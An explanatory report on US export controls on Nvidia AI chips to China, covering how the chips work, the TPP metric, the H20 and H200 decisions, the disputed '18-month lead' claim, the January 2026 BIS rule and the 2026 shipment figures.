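# Whether the US can keep an 18-month AI hardware lead over China while exporting advanced chips, and whether China still depends on US technology

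## What are AI chips, and why does the US restrict their sale to China?

AI chips are processors built for the large parallel calculations that train and run artificial intelligence models. The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used ones, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted which of them it may sell to China. The government has tightened and loosened these restrictions several times. In December 2025 President Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell Chinese customers the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best. Officials defended the decision by claiming that Chinese buyers would stay about 18 months behind the best American hardware and that buying American chips would keep them dependent on American technology.

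### Inside an AI chip

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Running the model means repeatedly multiplying those numbers by others and adding up the results. A multiplication followed by an addition is called a "multiply-accumulate", and an AI chip performs enormous numbers of them at the same time. Lockwood's *peak FLOPS* calculates the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, the company's leading chip in the first years after ChatGPT. The H100 has 528 specialised cores, each of which completes 512 multiply-accumulates per tick of the chip's clock, and the clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second. Counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations gives about 989 trillion operations a second, or 989 teraflops.

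People use "chip" for both a single piece of silicon (a die) and the finished device, which contains several. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, the logic die does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the data and feed it to the logic die. Both rest on an interposer, usually a sheet of silicon with thousands of fine copper wires, and the whole assembly is called the package. Manufacturers cannot make a single logic die much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM.

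Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, wired together into a cluster. The chips must keep exchanging partial results and sit idle while they wait for each other, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of the chips. Nvidia sells a rack that connects 72 chips. The Chinese company Huawei, whose Ascend chips are individually weaker, sells a system that connects 384 across 16 racks. Within limits, a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and much of the argument over exports depends on this.

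Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model for users. Training needs a great deal of arithmetic and fast links between chips. Inference also needs a lot of arithmetic while processing the user's request, but the model then generates its answer a fragment of a word at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each fragment. Memory speed usually limits how fast the chip can do this. A chip with modest arithmetic speed and fast memory is therefore poor for training but quite good for inference.

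### How to measure one

US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP). The definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, and appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

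The 2 is there because the industry counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations. The bit length corrects for precision, since a chip can usually process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The main threshold in the rules is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches at 300 teraflops with 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers. The H100 performs 989 teraflops at 16 bits, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

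Analysts often measure the total computing power of a company or country in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's TPP by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips. For example, *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023) listed the H20, a chip that Nvidia later designed for China, at 148 teraflops before its launch. That is a TPP of 2,368, or 0.15 of an H100, so a data centre with 100,000 H20s holds about 15,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI cautions that this on-paper comparison leaves out memory, links and software. The omission is serious for the H20 because memory was its strong point.

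Memory bandwidth is how much data the memory can pass to the logic die each second. According to Lockwood, the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second, so it can read its entire memory about 42 times a second. If a model filled that memory, and the chip had to read all of it to generate each fragment of text, a single user would get at most about 42 fragments a second, however fast the chip did the arithmetic.

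A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named in nanometres. Smaller numbers mean more densely packed transistors, the switches that make up a chip's circuits. Epoch AI estimates that an advanced Taiwanese 3-nanometre process fits roughly 224 million transistors into each square millimetre, and that the best Chinese process in mass production fits 113 million. An 800-square-millimetre chip would therefore hold about 179 billion transistors with the Taiwanese process and 90 billion with the Chinese one. A denser process lets a designer fit more arithmetic units on a chip, or run the same number on less power.

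### Who makes what

Nvidia and Huawei design AI chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's chips, while Huawei now relies mainly on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the leading Chinese manufacturer. The HBM comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, but CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is building up its own production. The Dutch company ASML supplies chipmakers with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* notes that the Dutch government blocks exports of ASML's most advanced machines to China.

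Much of this chain lies outside the United States, but nearly all of it uses American tools and know-how. According to The Wire China, a news magazine, the first Trump administration's 2019 restrictions on Huawei had little effect because suppliers argued that goods not shipped from the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the administration stopped TSMC from selling to Huawei by using the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made anywhere with American technology. The later controls on AI chips rely on the same rule.

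### From the 2022 rule to the H20

In August 2022 the Biden administration privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its two best chips, the A100 and the H100, in China. The general policy followed within weeks. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), Sullivan said the US had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors in key technologies. He rejected that approach for advanced logic and memory chips, saying "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

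The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule on 7 October 2022, restricting advanced chips and the equipment China might use to make its own. The official summary (BIS, 2022) lists the dangers as weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that advanced chips are used to train advanced AI models, which can improve the design and use of weapons.

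Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan, told The Wire China that the military rationale for the controls was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He thinks the Chinese army will get the computing power it needs whatever happens to Nvidia's sales, and that the controls are really about economic competition. The disagreement matters because export rules can't reliably keep out the fairly small number of chips that might meet an army's needs, but they can make a large difference to an economy that needs millions.

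Nvidia responded to each round of controls by designing a chip that stayed just within the limits. The 2022 rule covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links without reducing the arithmetic speed. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) and on Epoch AI's sales data.

| Chip for China | Parent chip | Sales began | What Nvidia reduced | US restriction |
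|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | October 2022 | Link speed, from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second | October 2023 |
| H800 | H100 | Late 2022 | Link speed, to 400 gigabytes a second | October 2023 |
| H20 | H100 | February 2024 | Number of computing cores | April 2025, reversed in July 2025 |

Buyers gave up little by using the A800 and H800. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models startled American observers in early 2025, used the H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of link speed and set the TPP threshold of 4,800 described above. It also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies, to stop sellers from avoiding the limit with small, efficient chips that buyers could combine. One person familiar with the debate over the threshold told The Wire China that the Commerce Department had wanted to let Nvidia keep selling something close to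 the A800, but that the other agencies and the White House refused.

The new rules left chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 uncontrolled if their performance density was below 3.2. The H20 met both conditions. Its TPP was 2,368, and its density was a little under 3 because its die was near the maximum size. The 2023 thresholds did not limit memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 96 gigabytes, more than the H100 had. Its limited computing power made the H20 weak for training, but its memory made it strong for inference, which became a much larger part of what AI developers needed shortly after the chip arrived.

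DeepSeek's success split opinion in Washington, according to *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group. Some took it as proof that the controls had failed. Others pointed out that DeepSeek had trained on chips bought before the rules covered them, and concluded that the government should restrict the H20 too. The second group briefly prevailed. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, as did any chip of equal memory or link bandwidth. Nvidia (2025) told investors in a filing that the government's stated concern was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter, and it wrote off $4.5 billion in surplus stock and purchase commitments.

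The ban lasted three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump on 10 July, and four days later the company announced that it would receive licences. It is still unclear why the administration changed course. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the chips were a concession in return for Chinese rare earth magnets, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate that there would be no such exchange. In August the government added the unusual condition that it receive 15 percent of the proceeds.

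Lutnick also made a strategic argument, according to Quartz. The US would sell China only its "fourth best" chip and "keep one step ahead of what they can build", so that Chinese developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack". David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, made a similar case in business terms. He argued that the H20 was outdated and that selling it would take market share from Huawei, according to *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025).

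Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Chinese leaders found the remark about addiction insulting and stepped up their efforts to move companies off foreign chips. Chinese officials raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip designed for China. In September, China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had broken antitrust terms dating from 2020. The Congressional Research Service suggests that some of this pressure may have been a bid for better chips, and the evidence does not rule that out. By November 2025, the US government was willing to license the H20, but the Chinese government did not want its companies to buy it.

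### Denial or continued sales

Over these three years, officials used the controls to pursue two aims that are hard to reconcile. The Biden administration wanted to deny China as much computing power as it could. Rhodium Group calls this approach "freeze-in-place", since the threshold stays fixed while American chips improve, which widens the gap. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, Chris McGuire, who helped develop the policy in government, gives two reasons it also covered older chips: enough of them together can train the most advanced models, and China could use spare chips to build data centres abroad that compete with American ones.

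The second Trump administration has leaned towards continued sales, to keep American products the standard in China. Rhodium Group calls this a "sliding scale", in which the US permits sales of better chips as Huawei's improve. The reasoning is that under a fixed threshold, Huawei would gain the whole Chinese market as soon as its chips were as good as the best the US allowed, along with the revenue to improve them further.

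Nvidia needs good chips to win Chinese customers away from Huawei and keep them, but selling those chips also adds to China's computing power. In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a congressional committee on China, proposed a compromise in which the US would sell only chips marginally better than the best China could make in commercial quantities, and would hold China's total computing power to 10 percent of America's.

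The committee objected in particular to tying the limit to American products, as "fourth best" does. Lutnick had used that phrase interchangeably with "one step ahead of what they can build," but the two can lead to very different limits. A limit tied to America's best chip rises with every new Nvidia generation, even if Huawei has made no progress, whereas a limit tied to China's best chip rises only when Chinese engineers make progress. A promise to keep Chinese buyers 18 months behind the best US hardware also ties the limit to American products.

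## Where did the 18-month figure come from, and what does it measure?

The figure comes from unnamed people who described the White House's thinking to reporters in the days around Trump's announcement of the H200 decision on 8 December 2025. No named official appears to have used it in public, and the reports differ on what is supposed to be 18 months behind what. It best matches the age of the H200, which Nvidia began shipping in 2024. If that is what it measures, it was accurate only briefly, because the chip keeps getting older.

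### Three days of reporting

The news site Semafor broke the story in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (Albergotti, 2025), which reported that the White House wanted a middle course between banning advanced chips and handing the Chinese market to local firms. The updated version of that story gives no figure in months. Quartz's follow-up described the H200s as "roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's cutting-edge chips", which is a comparison of Nvidia's products, not a description of US policy.

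On 9 December the figure appeared as part of the official reasoning. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Reprieve for Nvidia’s H200 Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) cited one person familiar with the deliberations, who said the US would have an 18-month advantage "in terms of what AI chips customers in each market receive". This is the most precise definition in the reports. It compares the chips customers receive, so it doesn't depend on how good China's own chips are.

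A day later, Semafor published a different version in Albergotti's *The biggest fear in the AI race* (2025). In this version, the administration would keep issuing licences so that approved Chinese companies stayed about 18 months behind the best available chips. The aim was to keep them "hooked" on American technology and less interested in developing alternatives. Semafor's sources described a standing policy, under which better chips would presumably follow, whereas Bloomberg's source had described the effect of approving one chip.

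Other outlets repeated the figure less precisely. Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei* summarised Bloomberg's story but attributed the 18-month lead to "administration aides", though Bloomberg had only one anonymous source. Asianet Newsable put the H200 roughly 18 months behind both Blackwell and Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. It can't be 18 months behind both, since Nvidia was already selling Blackwell chips and had not yet released Rubin.

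Officials who spoke on the record avoided numbers. Trump's post said that sales would go to "approved customers" and that Blackwell and Rubin were "not part of this deal". On 12 December Sacks called the H200 a "lagging" chip, according to TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, told a congressional hearing in January that it was a "suboptimal chip", according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). In April 2026 Lutnick told another congressional panel that the US was not selling Blackwell chips to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*.

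Bessent came closest to giving an official number, though he was speaking a month before the decision and about a different chip. According to the Washington Examiner's *China hawks urge caution as Bessent floats sales of top Nvidia chips*, he told CNBC that Nvidia might be able to sell Blackwell chips to China once they ranked "two, three, four down their chip stack". He said "I don't know" before guessing that this would take "12 or 24 months".

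### What might be 18 months behind what

Nvidia introduced the H200 in 2023 and began shipping it in 2024, according to TTNews, so by 8 December 2025 customers had been receiving the chip for between 11 and 23 months. An age of exactly 18 months would put the first shipments in June 2024. This matches Bloomberg's definition, by which a Chinese customer in December 2025 could buy what an American customer could buy in mid-2024.

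The time between the launches of the H200 and its successor, Blackwell, is a separate measure and was probably less than 18 months. Rhodium Group noted in July 2025 that Nvidia was already shipping Blackwell chips by the million. An 18-month gap would require the H200 to have first shipped in January 2024 and Blackwell in July 2025, but Nvidia would have needed several months to ship that many Blackwell chips. The H200 also belongs to the older Hopper generation, whose first chip, the H100, began shipping in 2022, according to Epoch AI. That generation was about three years old or more when Trump approved the H200.

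None of these intervals measures how much worse the older chip is. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell B200s, and that each exported H200 would displace B200s with 1.7 times its processing performance. These estimates imply that a B200 has about 2.3 times the processing performance of an H200 (1.7 divided by 0.75). Axios' *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors as Trump opens up* (2025) reports that Nvidia advertises a ratio of 30, which presumably applies to a particular task rather than to general arithmetic speed. Eighteen months of progress can therefore look small or very large, depending on what the buyer uses the chips for.

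People also use "18 months" loosely for the gap between American and Chinese technology. In an earlier interview, Sacks had estimated that China was one and a half to two years behind in chip design, according to TechSpot. That estimate is easy to confuse with the H200 figure, but it covers only design, and a company also has to manufacture what it designs. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. If that is right, selling the H200 would shrink the hardware gap between Chinese and American users from three or four years to about 18 months, even though it would keep Nvidia's best products for American customers.

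Sacks also once said China was three to six months behind. The White House later clarified that he meant AI models and that China's chips were still years behind, according to PC Gamer.

A country's total computing power depends on how many chips it has as well as how good they are. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the US advantage in total computing power at roughly 10 to 1. How many months that represents depends on how fast American computing power grows. Ten is about 3.3 doublings, so China is about 40 months behind if American computing power doubles every year, and about 20 months behind if it doubles every six months. The lag in available products, by contrast, would be 18 months whether China bought ten thousand H200s or two million. Officials told Semafor that the sales volume would be too low to matter, although the administration had not announced a limit.

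### One approval or a rolling delay

Bloomberg's and Semafor's versions of the policy give the same lag in December 2025 but different lags after that. If Washington approves the H200 and nothing newer, the lag grows by a month every month. To hold the lag near 18 months, Washington has to keep approving newer chips, including Blackwell and eventually Rubin.

Blackwell was shipping by July 2025, so an 18-month rule would have allowed its export to China by January 2027. Kratsios was still describing Rubin as a future product in January 2026, so the same rule couldn't allow Rubin's export before July 2027. The table compares this rule with a single approval, assuming the H200 first shipped in June 2024.

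| Date | Age of the H200, if it remains the best chip allowed | Newest generation allowed under a rolling 18-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 18 months | Hopper |
| January 2027 | 31 months | Blackwell, possibly for some months already |
| July 2027 | 37 months | Rubin, at the earliest |

Even a rolling delay would not keep the lag constant, because new chips come out at intervals. Suppose Nvidia launches a better chip every 12 months and the US allows each one to be exported to China 18 months after launch. The best chip in China would be 18 months old when exports began and 30 months old just before the next one replaced it. Chinese buyers would be one model behind American buyers for half of each year and two models behind for the other half.

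If Nvidia launched a new chip every 24 months, an 18-month delay would mean that Washington allowed exports of each chip six months before its successor came out. For those six months, Chinese buyers could buy the best chip Nvidia sold anywhere. An 18-month delay therefore guarantees a permanent gap only if Nvidia launches a better chip at least every 18 months.

The government's written rule looks more like a single approval. According to the Institute for Progress, the rule BIS issued in January 2026 permits case-by-case exports of Nvidia's H200 and the MI325X from its American rival AMD, both released in 2024. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that Nvidia said on 17 November 2026 it would stop selling H200s in China. The H200 was then about 29 months old, on the assumption used in the table.

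Critics had feared a rolling delay more than a one-time approval. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*, argued that if the government could no longer avoid selling H200s, it should limit the quantity and "absolutely cannot be giving away other future chips on a similar delay." But the hope of keeping Chinese developers on American technology is a reason to adopt such a delay. Approving only the H200 would protect the US lead but gradually lose Chinese customers. The H200 will be less attractive in 2027 than it was in 2025, particularly if Huawei improves, and customers who can never expect a better Nvidia chip have good reason to start moving to another supplier.

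### The old sliding scale

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, supported the H200 decision and called it a return to normal. In a passage that Albergotti quotes, he wrote that the US had managed technology exports for decades on a "sliding scale". American companies kept their most advanced technology to themselves and sold older products abroad, and those exports became more advanced as technology improved. Foreign customers then had less reason to develop alternatives, and their purchases funded American research.

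According to CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), the US used to block chip exports to China only if the product was designed for or likely to have a military use, or if the sale would impair America's ability to stay ahead in advanced commercial technologies with possible military applications. In the Washington Examiner, Bill Reinsch of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called this the "run-faster philosophy" of selling old chips and spending the proceeds on designing new ones to stay ahead.

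When Sullivan abandoned this approach in September 2022, he argued that chips were different from most exports. He called computing a "force multiplier" because advances in it lead to discoveries in nearly every scientific field and speed up military modernisation. He also said that the US faced a competitor determined to overtake it and "willing to devote nearly limitless resources to that goal". The sanctions imposed on Russia earlier that year had also persuaded him that controls could harm an adversary and wear down its military over time, as well as prevent particular sales.

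The two sides disagree partly about how useful older chips are. Under the sliding scale, a product two generations behind is considered safe to sell because the leader already has better ones. That makes less sense for AI chips than for products where only the best confers an advantage, because older AI chips are still powerful in large numbers.

Thompson replied that by 2025 the controls had the drawbacks of both policies. They had not stopped Huawei from building systems that could train large language models, though inefficiently, but they had cost Nvidia revenue and given "everyone in China" a motive to stop using American chips. He thought the US was losing its leverage without having been able to use it properly.

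Writing about the H20 five months before the H200 decision, Rhodium Group accepted that keeping China dependent on American technology had once been a workable strategy, but thought the 2022 controls had ended it. It expected Chinese firms to keep hedging against another cutoff. Rhodium also pointed out that if the US allows exports of better chips whenever Huawei improves, the Chinese government has an extra reason to support Huawei.

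A delay counted from Nvidia's launch dates would avoid that incentive, since Chinese progress would not make the next chip available for export any sooner. But it would also allow exports on schedule even when Chinese manufacturers had nothing comparable. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, raised this objection to Bessent's remarks about Blackwell. He told the Washington Examiner that the US should compare an old Nvidia chip with the best chip Huawei could make in China at the time, and should not sell the Nvidia chip if the difference was large.

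### The White House's view of Huawei

According to Bloomberg's source, officials did make a comparison with Huawei, and it strongly favoured Huawei. They considered options from exporting no AI chips to flooding the Chinese market with them. Trump settled on the H200 after concluding that it posed a lower security risk because Huawei already offered systems that performed comparably.

Bloomberg reported two findings behind this conclusion. Officials judged that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 linked Ascend chips, performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwells. They also concluded that Huawei would be able to make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026. In June 2025 the government had estimated that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year. If both findings were right, Chinese developers would lose little if the US refused to sell them the H200, and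 Huawei would have enough chips to take over the market Nvidia had left.

The comparison of systems makes Huawei's chips look stronger than they are. If 384 Ascends equal 72 Blackwells, each Ascend does about 19 percent of the work of a Blackwell. The House Select Committee on China (2025), which had proposed the 10 percent cap on China's computing power that summer, made this point in a letter to Lutnick four days after the announcement. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, accepted that the CloudMatrix 384 beat the NVL72 on a single-server benchmark, but noted that it needed more than five times as many chips. He also quoted the research firm SemiAnalysis: "China has no power constraints, just silicon constraints." Making up for weaker chips by linking more of them uses up the chips that China is short of.

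The production estimate is harder to judge, because the government has not published its reasoning. Other figures were much lower. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* mentions reports that Huawei was preparing to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Nvidia, which had a commercial interest in persuading Washington that Huawei was a formidable rival, gave the government a report in which 910C production reached 50,000 a month, or 600,000 a year, according to The Wire China. Even three million 910Cs would equal only about 560,000 Blackwells at the CloudMatrix ratio, and Nvidia was already shipping Blackwells by the million in 2025.

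Moolenaar questioned whether China could make the 910C in large numbers. The House Select Committee on China cited an analysis by TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, which found that the 910C's critical components came from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC had made nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company before the US government intervened. Huawei's past output was therefore weak evidence of what Chinese factories could produce. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire compared published chip specifications and production estimates and concluded that Huawei was falling further behind Nvidia.

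The White House may have had intelligence that its critics lacked, and Moolenaar asked Lutnick for a briefing on the evidence by 15 January 2026. But the assessment is also hard to reconcile with the 18-month claim. If Huawei's systems matched Nvidia's newest, the US had no 18-month hardware lead to preserve, and the figure described only which Nvidia products each country's customers could buy. If Huawei's systems were much worse, the H200 would give China something it couldn't make itself, and the sale was riskier than officials had supposed.

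Officials could partly resolve this difficulty by arguing that Huawei's hardware was competitive but its software was not. Albergotti reported that officials expected Chinese firms with access to good Nvidia chips to keep building on CUDA, the software layer for programming those chips, and to put less effort into Chinese alternatives. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who supports the controls, also expected Nvidia to sell many chips in China. He told Semafor this was "because Huawei chips are lousy," and credited the export controls for their poor quality.

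## What did the US allow, and how many H200s reached China?

The US allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to Chinese companies that the US government approved one by one, up to half the quantity Nvidia had shipped to American customers. Far fewer than that limit reached mainland China, mainly because the Chinese government withheld permission to import them. Tens of thousands had probably arrived by early November 2026, when about 600,000 more were reportedly in Hong Kong. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them.

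### The 25 percent charge

Trump's announcement of 8 December 2025, which followed an October summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, limited sales to approved customers and excluded Blackwell and Rubin chips. The US government was to receive 25 percent of the proceeds, up from the 15 percent it had asked for on the H20. Trump called the payment a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

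TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but Nvidia had to bring the chips bound for China into the United States before exporting them, and the government charged a 25 percent tariff when they arrived. The administration probably collected the money this way because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), noted that the government raised the tariff alongside the new export rule and used the same performance thresholds for both.

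### The rule of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of applications to sell chips such as the H200 to China. Officials had previously applied a "presumption of denial", meaning that they would normally refuse. Under the new rule, they could still refuse a licence to an exporter that met every condition. The bureau filed the rule on 13 January, and it took effect two days later.

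To qualify, a chip needs a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so its TPP is also about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20. Its advantage over the H100 is its memory, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the ceiling just above AMD's chip. The Blackwell B200 is far over the limit, with a TPP about 2.3 times the H200's.

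The performance limit alone would not block a chip with half the processing power of a B200, which would have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 18,000. Nvidia had responded to every earlier rule by cutting down a chip until it complied. Two other conditions prevent that here. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and exports are limited to 50 percent of the total TPP of the same product shipped to US customers for use in the country. A chip designed only for China would have no US sales, so its export allowance would be zero.

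The volume limit is half the number of chips shipped to American customers between the product's launch and the date of the licence application. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers since 2024, it could export 500,000. The limit rises as American sales increase. It doesn't depend on how much computing power China already has, unlike the House Select Committee's proposal to hold China's total to 10 percent of America's.

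The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, and that production for China will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. These conditions are easy to meet for H200s already in a warehouse, but harder for newly made ones if the Institute for Progress is right that making H200s delays production of B200s.

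Before export, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must check every shipment there, though it may test only a sample from each batch. The laboratory confirms that the chips perform as the application describes, but does not check where they end up. The requirement also gives exporters a reason to route every licensed chip through the United States, where the government can collect its tariff.

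The remaining conditions concern the buyer:

- The chips must not be for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and military users must not have remote access to them.
- The buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens its own customers.
- The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users in China, Russia and six other places, or with parent companies there.
- A buyer that rents out computing power must not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

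The exporter has to rely on the Chinese buyer for much of this information. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, but it does not explain in the rule how it would verify, for example, who was using a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

The relaxation applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wanted H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, officials would still presume that the licence application should be denied. The rule therefore makes it easier to send a chip to China than to a Chinese company's facility in a third country, where American officials might find it easier to carry out inspections.

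The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the rule's conditions are meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". This is a much weaker aim than keeping a fixed lead, because a US lead of any size would satisfy it, and the rule does not mention 18 months. The argument about dependence appears instead in the BIS press release, where Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

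### Slow approvals in two capitals

Selling an H200 to China now required a US export license and China's approval to import it. China gave its first approvals in late January 2026, within weeks of the American rule. By May the US had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

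These approvals led to few deliveries. On 14 July, six months after the rule, Kessler testified that exports had been minimal. The Information, a technology publication, reported that he had pressed his staff to approve licences faster, which suggests that slow US licensing caused some of the delay.

Also in July, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities of H200s. The chips were for training, and officials wanted the companies to favour Chinese chips for inference. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. The Chinese government was thus rationing H200s to limit the country's reliance on American technology, and reserving them for training, where it was hardest to use Chinese chips instead.

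ByteDance and Tencent received deliveries in August. Their licences reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips each, but most of those were to stay outside the mainland. US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so a chip shipped to a Hong Kong warehouse counts as an export to China, but it still needs the Chinese government's permission to enter the mainland.

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Another source said that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in recent months. Small quantities had also reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. The Chinese government had still not approved large-scale imports.

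Chinese companies wanted more chips. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which the US had not approved for sale to China, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that the export rules allowed.

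### How many chips were there?

Reports about H200 sales often mix up the numbers of chips ordered, licensed for export, approved for import and delivered. An order shows how many chips a customer wants, a licence limits how many Nvidia may send, and an import approval limits how many the buyer may bring in, but none of these shows that any chips have arrived.

| What the figure counts | Reported quantity | Date in 2026 |
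|---|---|---|
| Companies the US had approved as buyers | 10 | May |
| Chips Beijing might approve in total | Fewer than 200,000 | July |
| Chips covered by the licences of ByteDance and Tencent | Up to 100,000 each | August |
| Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China | $2.4 billion | Late July to 25 October |
| Chips obtained by several large internet companies | About 10,000 each | By early November |
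| Chips waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Early November |

The sales figure is the most reliable because Nvidia gave it to investors. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters story, reported that the figure covered all licensed Hopper-generation data-centre products, which also include the H20. H200 sales may therefore have been lower.

Prices give a rough idea of how many chips this was. If an eight-chip server cost about 2 million yuan (roughly $300,000) in late 2025, each H200 cost just under $40,000, including its share of the server. The chip alone would have cost less. At $25,000 to $40,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 60,000 to 96,000 H200s. That fits reasonably well with several companies receiving about 10,000 each and some of the remainder staying outside the mainland.

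The Hong Kong stockpile is harder to explain. Even at $25,000 a chip, 600,000 H200s would be worth $15 billion, more than six times Nvidia's reported sales for the quarter. Earlier sales are unlikely to make up the difference, since Kessler described exports up to mid-July as minimal. Nvidia may not have counted the stored chips as sold, or some may have reached Hong Kong outside the licensed channel. The estimate may also be too high, as it comes from two unnamed people. If Nvidia exported 600,000 H200s under the January rule, the volume limit implies that it had shipped at least 1.2 million to American customers.

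The sales Nvidia reported are too small to show what mass exports would do to the US lead. They made up about 2 percent of the company's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter. In processing performance, 96,000 H200s equal about 42,000 B200s, and Nvidia had been shipping Blackwell chips by the million since the previous year. The H200s would matter more to a single company. Ten thousand would be a useful addition to a Chinese developer's stock, and 100,000 in one place would be a large training cluster.

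The stockpile would matter more if Beijing released it, because 600,000 H200s have the processing performance of about 260,000 B200s. Concluding from the 2026 deliveries that H200 exports are harmless means assuming that the Chinese government will keep refusing most of the chips.

Officials told Semafor in December 2025 that sales would be too low to matter. They were right for most of the following year, but only partly because of American policy. Washington had approved the buyers, and at least two of them had licences for far more chips than large internet companies typically received. China's limit was tighter, and China could loosen it without US approval.

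The episode is also a poor test of whether Chinese companies would keep using American technology, because their government did not let them choose freely. The tripling of prices is good evidence that they still wanted Nvidia's chips in late 2026, but it doesn't show whether they would have spent less on Chinese alternatives if they could have bought as many H200s as they liked.

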